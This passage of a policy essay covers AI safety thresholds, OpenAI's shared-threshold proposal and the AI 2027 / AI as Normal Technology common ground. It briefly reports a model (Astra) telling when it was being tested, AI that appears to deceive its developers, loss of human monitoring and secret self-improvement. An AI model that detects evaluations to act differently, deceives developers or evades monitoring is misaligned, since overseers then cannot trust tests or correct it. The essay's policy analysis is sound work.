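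Anthropic also changed its threshold for automated research. The old policy would have required a detailed safety case once AI could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The February version required Anthropic to pursue the goals in its published safety plan once AI could compress two years of progress into one. METR's later figure was 1.97, just below this twofold threshold, but a precise threshold helps little when the measurement is uncertain.

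OpenAI has had similar difficulties. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. The researchers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

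An if-then law would bind competitors equally, which would remove that excuse. It would also have to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. If an inconclusive result counts as safe, companies have little reason to improve their tests. A legislature could instead require safeguards until the developer produces better evidence.

#### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed thresholds that would apply to every frontier developer (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would require a developer to show that its safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the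 thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Perplexity is easier to measure than a model's usefulness to a terrorist, but it is a much less direct sign of danger.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans that let a company continue whenever it can argue that its model is safe. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. If he is right, an honest regulator would have to reject every such model, and these plans would amount to a pause.

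Thresholds can also stop prompting action as people get used to what AI does. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what people in 2020 would have chosen as a reason to stop, such as AI that appears to deceive its developers, and argues that models have already done such things. Some of those thresholds may have been too cautious, since deception by a weak model can do little damage. But a company that moves a threshold after its model has crossed it should explain what it has learned since setting it, and a law could require this.

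### Evidence first, or action first?

Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, July 2025) that governments should base AI policy on evidence and also use policy to produce more of it. They want governments to encourage testing of models before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

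Earlier that year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research as evidence against their products accumulated. A high standard of proof is also easier to meet for harms that are familiar and easy to measure than for new ones, and AI companies can choose which of their own findings to publish.

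The two papers recommend many of the same measures. Casper and his co-authors set out 15 regulatory goals to help people identify and study AI risks, and meeting them would also produce the evidence that Bommasani and his colleagues want. It is harder to agree on what to do while evidence is missing. A government that acts only on proof of danger would do nothing in response to Anthropic's inconclusive biology results. Requiring proof of safety instead might lead it to block every capable model.

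Deadlines could make waiting for evidence less risky. A legislature could order developers to provide particular data within six months and impose modest safeguards automatically if they failed. Companies would then gain nothing by withholding evidence. A deadline wouldn't help if the necessary experiment took two years, so governments would still have to make some decisions without good evidence.

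### What the two camps agreed

In July 2025, three people who later worked on a joint essay attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years between people who expected superintelligence soon and people who expected AI to remain a normal technology, and were surprised to find none. The joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk that November. It lists 11 points on which the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams agree.

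They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, which they defined roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. They thought this would probably not happen before 2029. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if strong AGI were developed and deployed within a decade.

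Both groups wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and no autonomous AI control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They agreed that ordinary use of AI was generally good, partly because it would help defenders learn to use the technology, but that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous and governments should watch for it.

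#### Whether the agreement has lasted

The shared forecast held for about a year. In the essay, the *AI 2027* team gave median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds of comparable AI before 2028. The essay also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which already looks wrong, at least for mathematics.

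Much of the agreement on policy remains. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test repeatedly whether AI can do open-ended research, which could provide the early warning both groups wanted.

The disagreement over whether to slow AI development has become much more urgent. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. On the same day, Kapoor and colleagues criticised people who treat slowing AI capabilities as the main way to keep society safe.

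Lifland also doubts that small delays are enough. He estimates that Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days because its other research would continue. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so he wants to stop AI research soon and use the time to negotiate. If talks failed, he would have the US resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

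Governments can adopt the policies both groups support without settling that dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that even these relatively easy policies would be a huge challenge, and that if governments couldn't manage them, there was little hope for more radical ones. As of December 2026, no US federal law requires frontier developers to publish their safety measures or accept an independent audit.
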